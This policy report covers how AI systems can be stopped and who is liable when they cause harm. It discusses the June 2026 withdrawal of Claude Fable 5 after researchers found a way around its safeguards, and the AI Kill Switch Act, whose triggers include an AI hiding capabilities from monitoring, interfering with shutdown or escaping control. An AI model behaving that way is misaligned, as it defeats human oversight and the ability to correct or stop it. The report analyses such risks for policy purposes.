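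Vietnam divides responsibility for stopping a system more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and the state agency can require a suspension whether or not they have acted. For systems that were already running when the law took effect, the agency can also intervene before any harm occurs if it finds a risk of serious harm. That power lasts only for a transition period of 12 to 18 months.

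These three jurisdictions account for most of the binding rules that Perez found in a survey of forty AI laws, standards and company policies. Only seven of the forty require or authorise a stop, and three of those apply to a system in operation. The other four (South Korea's AI Basic Act, two Chinese measures and a Californian law on labelling AI content) mostly apply to a service or a customer's licence to use a system.

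The figure of seven in forty slightly understates how much the law covers. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, none of which has a stop rule. Counting them as one entry would make it seven of 28. The list also includes voluntary standards and company policies, which could not bind anyone by law, and it leaves out traffic law, under which California has suspended driverless permits. The choice of entries has less effect on the finding that none of the forty specifies who may authorise a restart, or on what evidence. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provide for delaying or withholding a model, but not for halting one that is already running.

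### What stopped AI systems in practice

Perez also studied how often anybody stops a harmful AI system, using the AI Incident Database, a non-profit's public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Perez set aside 80 incidents to develop the method, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400 by whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether it could have been stopped. Perez resolved disagreements between the models using rules written beforehand and excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental, leaving 1,213.

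| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 |
| A private decision, such as the developer withdrawing it | 76 |
| An order from a government body | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud company cutting it off | 34 |
| A technical stop built into the system | 32 |

Nothing stopped the system in 80% of the incidents. Of the 241 stops that did occur, only 32 were built-in. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016, within a day of its first racist posts, which is typical of the private decisions to stop a system.

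In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system and did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but in 506 nobody had the legal authority to perform or compel one, and in 126 the technology did not exist. An example of missing authority is COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict reoffending. It stayed in use for years after journalists had documented its racial skew, because no institution had the job of reviewing or withdrawing it.

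The pattern reverses for agents, with authority missing in five cases and technology in 30. Physical harms show a similar split, 13 to 51. But 15 of the 30 agent cases involve vehicles and eight involve robots. Only six concern software agents like B's, too few to show what is usually missing with a purchasing agent. People stopped 32% of the agentic systems, compared with 18% of the systems that did not act on their own. Perez cannot tell whether this is because people are warier of agentic systems or because the systems are more dangerous.

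The classifications are only moderately reliable. The two models agreed on what stopped the system in 80% of incidents and on whether a stop was possible in 60%. Their agreement scores were 0.46 and 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. There is no agreement figure for the split between authority and technology. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and found that five needed correcting.

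A rule about deepfakes affects the split even more. The models were instructed to treat harm from AI-generated content on platforms as a legal gap, on the reasoning that the main thing missing was a duty to remove it. It could equally be called a technical gap, since there is no reliable filter. When Perez reversed the 78 cases in which the rule had settled a disagreement, the legal share fell from 80% to between 68% and 77%. But both models cited the rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. Counting all 249 as technical would lower the legal share to about 41%, and leaving them out would lower it to 67%. The claim that the gap is usually a lack of authority therefore depends largely on how deepfakes are classified.

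The database favours failures that people can see, and a stop that prevented harm may never be recorded, so 80% is probably too high for AI systems in general. Some harms also end before anyone can react. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry and killed its driver, and no court or agency could have intervened in those seconds. Half the incidents date from 2024 or earlier, when few agents were in use. These problems least affect the finding that institutions ended far more of the reported harms than built-in switches did.

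### The June 2026 directive

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Claude Mythos 5, a version with some safeguards lifted, only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies. Three days later the US government made Anthropic withhold both from foreigners, and the company withdrew them from everyone.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June, 5:21 pm in Washington | The Commerce Department orders Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees |
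| The same evening | Anthropic disables both models for all customers |
| 26 June | The government lets selected organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with an order to cut off foreign customers. The company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time. It therefore cut off all customers, including Americans, because that was the only way to comply in time.

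The government cited national security without giving details. A report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards prompted the directive, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic objected the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the method had exposed only a few minor software flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process "grounded in technical facts".

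Outsiders cannot tell whether the threat was serious, because the government never published its evidence and Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in playing down the danger. Before the models came back, Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the method, which suggests that there was something worth fixing. It does not suggest that a worldwide withdrawal was the right way to fix it.

The legal basis was also uncertain. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, it was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence. The department has often used such letters for chip exports to China. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) points out that the order extended a law about transferring technology to merely using it. After the letter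 became public, a former Commerce adviser quoted by Gizmodo said it was so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access at all. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

CEPA, a Washington think tank, stresses that Anthropic was already in court with the same administration over military use of its models, and adds that the British and American governments had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, accepts that the cybersecurity concern may have been legitimate and rejects the idea that Washington deliberately used a "kill switch" against its allies. Both could be right, because the risk could have been real and also a convenient reason to act against Anthropic. Without published reasons, nobody outside the government can tell, and officials who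 acted in good faith cannot prove that they did.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July two members of Congress proposed a power designed specifically to stop running AI systems. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which is still a bill, would cover companies that offer an AI system to others, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, and used more than $100 million worth of computing to develop it. A might be covered, but B almost certainly would not be.

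Each company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these, in proportion to the danger, after deciding that one of four kinds of incident had occurred outside structured testing:

- somebody or something interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
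- the system did something unintended that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in damage;
- the system hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system escaped control, which includes pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The company would have to preserve the model and its records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed the order. The government would then verify this, for example by inspection. Disobeying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

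A supporter quoted by the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the bill's sponsor, argues that no law now guarantees that the largest developers can shut down their systems. The bill would fill that gap. It would also allow suspending one account or pattern of use, which is clearly better than cutting off everyone.

The triggers are less well drafted. The Secretary must wait until an incident "has occurred", so ten people may have to die before an order is possible. Yet the last trigger, pursuing an unintended goal, is very wide. It would arguably cover an agent built on A's model that looked for discounts instead of buying what C had asked for. The bill probably would not have authorised the June order, because its triggers do not include a user's way around safeguards. It is also unclear whether the bill would cover the July intrusion into Hugging Face, which began during a test. The bill would not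 prevent the government from using export controls again.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. On this timetable, Anthropic could have had the Secretary's answer by 17 June 2026. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court, no date on which an order lapses and no conditions for switching the system back on.

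### Emergency power and the risk of abuse

The case for an emergency power is that some harm spreads faster than a court can act, and that a company losing money every hour its system is stopped has a reason to doubt the danger. Aviation shows that such a power can work on incomplete evidence. In March 2019 the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of a second fatal crash, before investigators had established the cause. It was the last of the world's main regulators to do so, which suggests that officials are not always too quick to stop things. Each aircraft could fly again only after receiving the specified repairs.

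Wrongful stops also do damage. Security professionals who used Fable 5 to defend their systems lost access to it along with everyone else. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, asks whether the government now has a kill switch it can use whenever somebody reports a vulnerability. All software has vulnerabilities, so a power this easy to trigger would let officials choose which company to punish.

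Court review is only a partial check on orders to stop. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Department of the Interior banned deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the ban as too broad, so the department withdrew it and issued another with the same effect. An appeals court later held that this was not contempt, because the judge's order had covered only the first ban. Meanwhile, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

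Perez proposes a more limited emergency power than the one in the bill. An order would have to identify the activity to stop, disrupt other users as little as possible and give reasons. It would lapse after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary. It would also have to state the conditions for restarting and who may certify that the company has met them.

If the government had given reasons in June, Anthropic would have had something specific to contest or fix. A restart condition, such as a filter that blocks the reported method, would have given both sides the same target from the first day. An expiry date would have required the government to justify each further week. Officials can give their reasons to the company and a court in confidence if publishing them could teach attackers the method. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing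 Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States has no trusted process for evaluating such risks. Without one, a court would have little to rely on besides the claims of the company and the government.

Perez also wants the agency to be able to give orders to the companies that host models and supply computing, because no law in force covers them. This would help against an agent whose operator cannot or will not stop it, but it would let one official take offline any firm that rents a server, so the limits on the power would matter more. Perez also discusses processors that stop unless somebody regularly renews their authorisation. These seem riskier still, since an official could shut a company down by not renewing the authorisation, and there might be no order for a court to review.

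The proposal also covers ordinary failures. Deployers such as B would report serious incidents to the authority and the provider at the same time, rather than to the provider first. If a deployer had credible evidence that a system should stop, the authority would have to investigate and give a reasoned decision by a deadline. This would involve the people who see the system at work, whom existing stop rules mostly leave out.

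### Stopping the purchasing agent halfway through its orders

At 4 pm on a Tuesday, C notices that B's agent has started to make mistakes. It has five tasks in progress.

| Task | State at 4 pm | If the agent simply stops |
|---|---|---|
| Paper, €60 | In the basket | Nothing happens |
| Forty chairs, €6,800, with C's approval | The agent has sent the order; D has not replied | B does not know whether it has bought chairs |
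| Desks, €1,800 | D has accepted; payment is due today | B pays late |
| Printer, €1,500 | The agent ordered two by mistake; free cancellation ends at 4:10 | B owns a second printer |
| Chair delivery | The agent has passed it to a freight agent | The freight agent carries on |

Machinery standards distinguish between cutting the power at once and bringing a machine to a controlled stop. C faces the same choice. Suppose B's only switch stops everything, and nobody else can cancel the printer in time. At 200 orders in an eight-hour day, the agent will place about four more by 4:10. If the fault makes B overpay by €100 per order, waiting costs about €400 and saves €1,500, so C should wait. If the agent is sending €2,000 per order to a fraudster's bank account, waiting costs about €8,000, so C should stop it now and accept the second printer.

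A separate switch for new orders and payments would spare C this choice, because the agent could still cancel the printer. B's plan for a controlled stop might then be:

1. Block new orders and payments at the bank and the suppliers as well as in the agent's software.
2. Let the agent finish only the steps that reduce harm, such as cancelling the printer, while C watches.
3. Shut it down, cancel its credentials and the freight agent's, and tell the haulier whom to call.
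4. Copy the logs to a place that the agent cannot reach.
5. List the open orders from the suppliers' records and the bank statement, since the agent's own list may be wrong.
6. Have a named person complete, cancel or dispute each one.

If the restarted agent finds the chair order without a confirmation, it may send the order again, and B will get eighty chairs. B can prevent this by giving every order a unique number and agreeing with D that D's system will reject a repeated one. Before the restart, someone other than the engineer who repaired the agent should check that it now handles the case that went wrong. For the first week, the agent could run with a limit of €200 instead of €2,000.

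None of this helps if the stop comes from outside. The June directive reached Anthropic at 11:21 pm Paris time, when a European firm whose agent ran on Fable 5 would probably have had nobody at work to finish its orders. Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to be able to provide a minimum service without AI. B has no such duty and needs only D's telephone number and an up-to-date list of open orders that a person can read.

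## Who is liable today when an AI system causes harm?

Someone must still bear the cost of the second printer after the purchasing agent is switched off. The EU, Britain and the United States have no general law on compensation for harm caused by AI agents, so anyone who wants firm B or developer A to pay has to use older law, most of it designed for people and objects.

| Source of law | Status on 5 December 2026 |
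|---|---|
| Contract, negligence and responsibility for employees | In force; details differ by country |
| EU Product Liability Directive of 1985 | Covers products marketed before 9 December 2026 |
| EU Product Liability Directive of 2024 | Covers products marketed from 9 December 2026 |
| California's AB 316 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| British regulators' guidance and joint statement on agents | Not binding, but the laws they explain are |

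### Why the AI system itself cannot pay

An AI system is not a legal person and owns nothing, so a judgment against it would be worthless. B's agent may use a payment card with a €10,000 limit, but the money belongs to B.

In 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Another page on the same website ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. Air Canada suggested to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

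The tribunal rejected Air Canada's defence in February 2024. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning is persuasive. If a company could avoid liability by blaming its software, it would have a financial incentive to replace staff with chatbots.

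### Four routes to compensation

| Route | What the claimant must prove | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | A promise, a breach of it and a loss | Usually works only between the parties |
| Negligence | A duty to take care, careless conduct, and a loss that the carelessness caused | Often excludes losses of money alone |
| Product liability | A defect, damage of a kind the law covers, and a link between them | Excludes most business losses in the EU |
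| Responsibility for others | That the wrongdoer was acting on the defendant's behalf | Needs a wrongdoer who is a legal person |

A contract claim is the simplest route if someone broke a promise to B. If seller D agrees to deliver forty chairs and sends thirty, B can usually claim without showing that D was careless. B's contract with A is less useful, because A probably promised access to a model, not correct orders. If so, the agent can buy the wrong chairs without A breaking the contract.

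A negligence claim depends on what a reasonable firm would have done. Suppose B tested employee C with 100 fake orders, found that C caught 14, and changed nothing. A claimant who obtained those results would have good evidence of carelessness. Not testing at all may not protect B either, because a court could find that careless too. The standard is also likely to rise. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) reports a warning from the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit that conduct which seems reasonable today may look negligent once industry standards harden.

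In many countries, people who have lost only money can rarely recover it through negligence law. Moffatt succeeded because an exception covers people who reasonably rely on careless information. The local furniture maker whom B's agent wrongly left off its shortlist had not relied on any such information, and B had made her no promises. She would probably lose under all four routes.

Product liability is a form of strict liability, so the claimant has to show that the product was defective but not that its maker was careless. In the United States it is mostly state law, and courts are still working out how it applies to software. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue such claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies over the death of her 14-year-old son, and the parties later settled. Florida's attorney general has since sued OpenAI on a similar theory, according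 to PYMNTS.

Under the last route, an employer must pay for harm that an employee carelessly causes at work, and a firm must honour contracts that its representatives make for it. This can include a contract that exceeds a private spending limit, if the firm led the other side to believe that the representative had authority to make it.

### Is an AI agent like an employee?

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority states in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that a business is responsible for what its AI agent does "in the same way" as for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law may have to compensate customers and pay a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The guidance would apply if B's agent refused a customer a refund she was owed, but it would not help D, because D is a business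 selling to another business.

The CMA and three other British regulators cooperate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement of 30 October, outlines how existing law applies to agents that act for individuals. In a letter to ministers on 16 November, the DRCF (2026) set out what the four regulators expect of firms that launch such agents. Neither document creates new liability. The law firm Wiggin quotes a DRCF warning that greater autonomy, cascading errors and opaque dealings between agents "may make it harder to establish responsibility". Even if one firm is fully responsible in principle, a victim may struggle to find out which firm that is.

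The comparison with employees is also imperfect. An employer is liable for an employee's carelessness because the employee did something wrong, but software cannot be careless in the legal sense. The victim therefore has to find a careless human, such as a manager who gave the agent too much access. If everybody at the company acted reasonably, the victim of an agent's mistake might lose a case they would have won if a clerk had carelessly made the same mistake.

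*Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026) reports remarks by Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September. Ferguson said he would resist describing agents as actors that "break loose", because nobody blames a tool for doing what somebody told it to do. He added that when companies had described systems as beyond human control, later reviews of the audit trails had shown that the systems were following instructions.

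These were conference remarks and are not legally binding. They work well for the case of a manager who tells an agent to do something illegal and then blames the software. They are less helpful when C asks for twenty chairs and the agent orders forty, because nobody told it to order forty. Someone must still decide whether the firm that used the tool or the firm that made it should bear the loss.

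### Workday, Perplexity and California's AB 316

*Mobley v. Workday* may extend responsibility to the tool's supplier. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software. All of them rejected him, one at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday, rather than each employer, for discrimination.

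Workday replied that it was not the employer. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the main claims proceed on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday, which made it their agent under discrimination law. The agent in this theory is Workday the company, although PYMNTS describes the screening tool as the agent. The difference matters because only a legal person can be a defendant. In May 2025 the judge let the age discrimination claim go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling establishes that the software discriminates.

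If the theory succeeds, a vendor that ranks applicants for B could be directly liable to those it ranks low. A would probably not be liable under this theory, because it supplies a general-purpose model and has not agreed to perform any part of B's hiring. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) argues that important gaps in liability for agents remain, especially for AI model developers.

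In the most important 2026 ruling on an agent's acts, the Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's shopping Assistant as a tool and its user as the person who accessed Amazon. The court was interpreting an anti-hacking statute and awarded no compensation, but a court that applied the same reasoning to a purchase would treat B, not A, as the buyer of the chairs.

A California statute, AB 316, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously.

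Where the law bars defendants from arguing that an AI model acted on its own, the effect is probably modest. The claimant must still prove negligence, a defect or some other ground for liability. The defendant may still present evidence that somebody else was at fault or that no reasonable firm could have foreseen what the model did. The foreseeability argument may be a valid defence, even though it can rest on the same facts as the barred one.

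### What the EU's new Directive covers

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) lets injured people claim compensation without proving fault. It matters for AI chiefly because it settles an old dispute by treating software as a product, however the customer gets it, including through the cloud. Free and open-source software falls outside the Directive if nobody supplies it commercially, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for the software's defects.

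A directive takes effect through national laws, and EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for passing them. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there cannot sue a company on the basis of the Directive itself. She can ask the court to interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as the wording allows, or in some circumstances claim compensation from the state.

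Several companies can be liable as the manufacturer of one agent:

- the company that develops it, even if only for its own use;
- a company that sells it under its own brand;
- the maker of a defective component, such as the underlying model;
- a company that substantially modifies it outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service.

B built its purchasing agent on A's model and does not sell the agent. Under the clause on own use, B still appears to be the agent's manufacturer, with A as the manufacturer of a component. If the model is defective, an injured person can claim the full amount from either A or B. If A is outside the EU, the injured person may be able to claim from A's authorised representative in the EU. The AI Act requires most foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint one.

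A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. An agent that always overpays for chairs is not defective in this sense, because it makes nobody less safe. The manufacturer must allow for foreseeable misuse, including lapses of concentration, and warnings in the manual do not make a dangerous product safe. If A relies solely on C to prevent harmful actions by carefully reading 200 requests a day, A may find it hard to blame C for missing one.

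The 1985 law judged a product as it was when it left the factory, because the manufacturer had no control over it after that. The Directive now treats software as within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can update it. If A's model is safe in January and a March update makes it delete files, A cannot defend itself by proving that the January version was safe. A is also liable if the defect is a missing security update, unless the owner failed to install one that A had supplied.

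In law, a substantially modified product is a new product. If B connects its purchasing agent to the warehouse forklifts, the agent has a new purpose and poses a new danger, so it would probably count as new from that day. Substantial modification also brings older systems under the new rules. An agent that B first used in November 2026 stays under the 1985 Directive until it is substantially modified, which can happen through an update or the agent's own continued learning.

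The Directive's biggest limits concern the kind of loss. Only a natural person can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. The Directive does not cover property used exclusively for work or data used even partly for work. Pure financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination are not grounds for a claim by themselves. The woman whom B's agent wrongly rejected for a job therefore cannot claim under the Directive, and neither can B when its agent wastes money.

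### Evidence, presumptions and defences

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. For an AI system, the defendant holds most of the evidence, so a court can order the defendant to disclose whatever evidence is necessary and proportionate. It can also require the defendant to compile records that did not exist in that form and to present technical material understandably. The court must protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who may read a document. The defendant can also ask for evidence from the claimant.

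If the evidence still falls short, the court may have to presume part of the case:

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose evidence as ordered | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule | The product was defective |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and this kind of defect typically causes this kind of damage | The defect caused the damage |
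| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The likely defect, the likely link, or both |

The second row includes products that lack legally required logging. Once the AI Act's logging duty applies, this will help people injured by a high-risk system, but not people harmed by the purchasing agent while it buys chairs.

The rule in the last row, for cases where proof is too difficult, poses the greatest risk to manufacturers. The Directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example of complex technology. Its example of a complex causal link is one that the claimant could prove only by explaining an AI system's inner workings. Almost any claim about a modern AI system could meet that description, so a rule for difficult cases might become the normal rule for AI. However, the claimant must still show that a defect was likely, and the defendant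 can contest every element, including whether proof was too difficult. Much will depend on how readily national judges accept that it was, and they have no cases under the new rules to follow yet.

A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving one of several defences. It is not liable if someone else released the product against its will, or if the defect resulted from obeying a legal requirement. A component maker can argue that the defect came from the design of the whole product. A would argue that the model worked properly and that B gave it permission to delete files without a check.

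The most contested defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced scientific knowledge available while the product was under the manufacturer's control. It will not help A with well-known faults, such as inventing facts or obeying instructions hidden in a web page, but it might help with behaviour that no researcher had seen before. However, the preamble states that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm. A court could reconcile the defence with the preamble by asking whether researchers knew of the general danger, even if nobody had predicted the particular act. Member states may remove this defence for some types of product.

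A hacker's contribution to the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect let the hacker in. The victim's carelessness can reduce it, for instance if she ignored a safety update. Claims normally expire ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

### How contracts move losses to users

Since the Directive does not cover purely financial losses, contracts decide who bears most of the losses that a purchasing agent is likely to cause. Suppose B pays A €50 a month, and A's terms cap A's liability at a year's fees. If a faulty update makes the agent waste €4,000, B recovers €600 at most. B may recover nothing if A has also disclaimed any promise that the model's output will be accurate. The terms may also require B to reimburse A when an outsider sues A over something B's agent did, in which case B bears the loss even if the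 outsider wins against A.

According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear the losses it causes.

Such a warning does not decide who bears the loss, because American law limits what consumers lose through unauthorised electronic transfers, and a contract cannot waive that protection. But if a customer gives another person access to her account, that person's transfers generally count as authorised until she tells the bank that they no longer are. The customer therefore bears the loss if a court treats the agent like that person. She also bears it if the court treats the agent as her tool, because the transfer is then her own. Her case is strongest if a fraudster hijacks the agent, because she can argue that the fraudster made the transfer, but it is unclear whether she would win after handing over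 her password.

As PYMNTS reports, a contract between a vendor and a business does not bind consumers or regulators, and courts may closely examine a disclaimer by the party that designed or controlled the agent. Under the EU Directive, no contract can exclude or cap what a manufacturer owes an injured person. A firm that uses a small software company's product as a component may agree not to seek reimbursement from that company, but this does not affect the victim's claim. In Britain, a business cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and other exclusions in its standard terms must generally be reasonable. EU law also protects consumers from unfair standard terms, but a business such as B has less protection in most member states.

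### Three harms by the purchasing agent

Assume that B first used its agent after 9 December 2026, in an EU country that has adopted the Directive.

| Harm | Who probably pays | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| A mistaken €4,000 order | B | Whether B can cancel the order because of the mistake |
| A colleague's private photos deleted | B, perhaps with A | Whether the defect was in A's model or in B's setup |
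| A visitor hurt by a falling shelf | B | Whether the agent was defective, which decides whether A may have to pay |

**The €4,000 order.** C asks for twenty chairs. The agent orders forty for €4,000 without asking for approval, despite B's €2,000 limit. The contract probably binds B, because the order came from B's account and D did not know about the limit. As a business, B does not have the 14-day right to return online purchases that consumers normally have. It has only the rights that D's terms or national law provide.

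National law on mistakes might release B from the contract. In 2005 Germany's Federal Court of Justice let an online shop cancel the sale of a laptop because a software fault had changed the price, which a person had entered correctly, from €2,650 to €245. B's agent misjudged how many chairs to buy, and a court might call that a bad decision, which does not justify cancelling. In 2020, by contrast, Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine. The court upheld them because the person who programmed the winning side's software had not known that the other side would be making a mistake. By that reasoning, B would have to show that somebody at D knew of the error or set out to exploit such errors.

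If B cannot cancel, it has little chance of passing on the loss. A's terms probably cap or exclude the claim, the Directive does not cover this kind of loss, and C asked for the right number of chairs. B's best protection is a return clause in its contract with D.

A colleague has linked her phone to B's file storage. The agent deletes her family photos while clearing space for its invoices, and a recovery company charges her €600 to restore them. Because she did not use the photos for work, the Directive covers her loss if the agent was defective. She can claim from B as manufacturer, and also from A if the fault lay in the model. She does not have to work out how A and B should split the cost.

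Small changes in the facts would alter the answer. If a free backup exists, she has probably suffered no material loss. If she also used the photos in a company brochure, she has no claim under the Directive because they were partly work data. The Directive also does not cover the loss in Hennis's example from a sales department, where an agent wrongly merges two customer records and destroys one customer's history.

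Data protection law protects information about people, whether or not anyone uses it for work. If the agent deletes B's list of employees' home addresses, the Directive does not apply, but an employee can claim under the GDPR if B broke its duties and this caused her real harm. B then avoids liability only by proving that it was in no way responsible for the event. Many employees would find it hard to show any harm, since B can ask them for their addresses again.

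**The falling shelf.** C asks for brackets that can hold 60 kilograms. The agent buys brackets rated for 20, a caretaker fits them without reading the label, and the shelf falls and breaks a visitor's wrist. D is probably not liable, because the brackets it sold matched their description. B is probably liable, because the caretaker was careless at work, and B's liability insurer may pay. If the victim were B's employee, the national scheme for accidents at work might replace her claim against B.

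The visitor may also want to sue A, particularly if B is insolvent and has no insurance. She would have to show that the model was defective and caused her injury. A could reply that the agent supplied wrong information about brackets, and that information is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice accepted a similar argument in 2021, under the old Directive. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to treat rheumatic pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and injured her foot, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product.

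The visitor could answer that the agent did more than give advice, because it bought the brackets itself, and that the new Directive covers damage software causes "through its execution". That seems the better view of an agent that acts. A's argument would be stronger if the agent had only recommended the brackets and C had ordered them, even though the injury would be the same. The visitor would also have to show that a purchasing tool which confuses 20 kilograms with 60 is less safe than the public may expect. The caretaker's carelessness would not reduce her claim against A, but A could argue that this carelessness, and not the model, caused the accident.

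## How should liability be divided among developer, deployer and user?

The visitor with the broken wrist faces two firms that can each blame somebody else. Developer A can point to the caretaker who ignored the label, firm B can point to the model that bought the wrong brackets, and either may point to employee C, who asked for them. Courts now settle this case by case, and legislators in Brussels and Washington are debating whether to decide more of it in advance. They disagree partly because they want liability to do four different things:

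- pay victims;
- make whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply do so;
- spare people from paying for what they could not control;
- keep useful products on the market.

These aims conflict. Victims are most likely to be compensated if they can sue the richest company, but that company may have done nothing wrong. Requiring proof of fault is better for A and B, but the visitor must then pay her own medical bills if everyone was reasonably careful.

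### A harm of €1 million

Suppose B's agent has a 10% chance this year of causing €1 million of harm to outsiders, for example by leaking passwords that suppliers gave it. If A alone spends €20,000 to fix a weakness in the model, the chance falls to 4%. If B alone spends €30,000 to monitor the agent, the chance falls to 5%. If both act, it falls to 2%.

| Precaution | Cost of precaution | Expected harm | Total |
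|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | €0 | €100,000 | €100,000 |
| A's fix | €20,000 | €40,000 | €60,000 |
| B's monitoring | €30,000 | €50,000 | €80,000 |
| Both | €50,000 | €20,000 | €70,000 |

The fix alone is the cheapest. Monitoring on top of it would cost €30,000 and prevent only another €20,000 of expected harm.

If B must pay for all the harm, it compares €100,000 with €80,000 and decides to monitor. B would do even better by paying A to make the fix. B would gain from any price below €40,000, and A would accept anything above €20,000. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that parties who can bargain easily will find the cheapest arrangement whoever the law makes liable.

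A's customers cannot easily bargain. If 50 firms shared this risk equally, the fix would cut each firm's expected loss from €2,000 to €800. No firm would pay €20,000 alone to save €1,200, and each would hope that the others paid. B also cannot easily check whether A made the fix.

If A must pay for all the harm, it expects to pay €100,000 without the fix and €60,000 with it, so it makes the fix. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the party in A's position the cheapest cost avoider. A would also make the fix under an equal split, because its half of the €60,000 reduction in expected harm is €30,000, which is more than the fix costs. If A bore only 30% of the loss, the fix would reduce its share by €18,000, which is less than the fix costs, so A would skip it.

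These results depend on the numbers. If monitoring cost €15,000, the cheapest choice would be for A to make the fix and B to monitor, for a total of €55,000. Liability on A alone would then give B no reason to monitor. A better rule would make B pay if it had failed to monitor, and A pay otherwise. B would monitor to avoid liability, and A would still make the fix, because it would cost €20,000 and save €30,000.

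The party best placed to prevent a harm depends on the harm, so the calculation does not show that developers should always pay. The developer is better placed to stop a model from obeying instructions hidden in a web page, and the deployer is better placed to limit what the agent may spend. A legislature that fixes one split of liability for every harm has to guess who could best prevent each one. In *AI Agents & Liability*, Pan, Swaroop and colleagues propose using technical research to work out which harms each party could have foreseen, and so who could best have prevented them.

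### A developer that cannot pay

Now suppose A is a start-up with only €300,000, so it cannot lose more than that, however large the harm. Without the fix, its expected loss is 10% of €300,000, or €30,000. With the fix, its expected loss is €20,000 plus 4% of €300,000, or €32,000. A therefore skips the fix, and a victim recovers less than a third of her loss.

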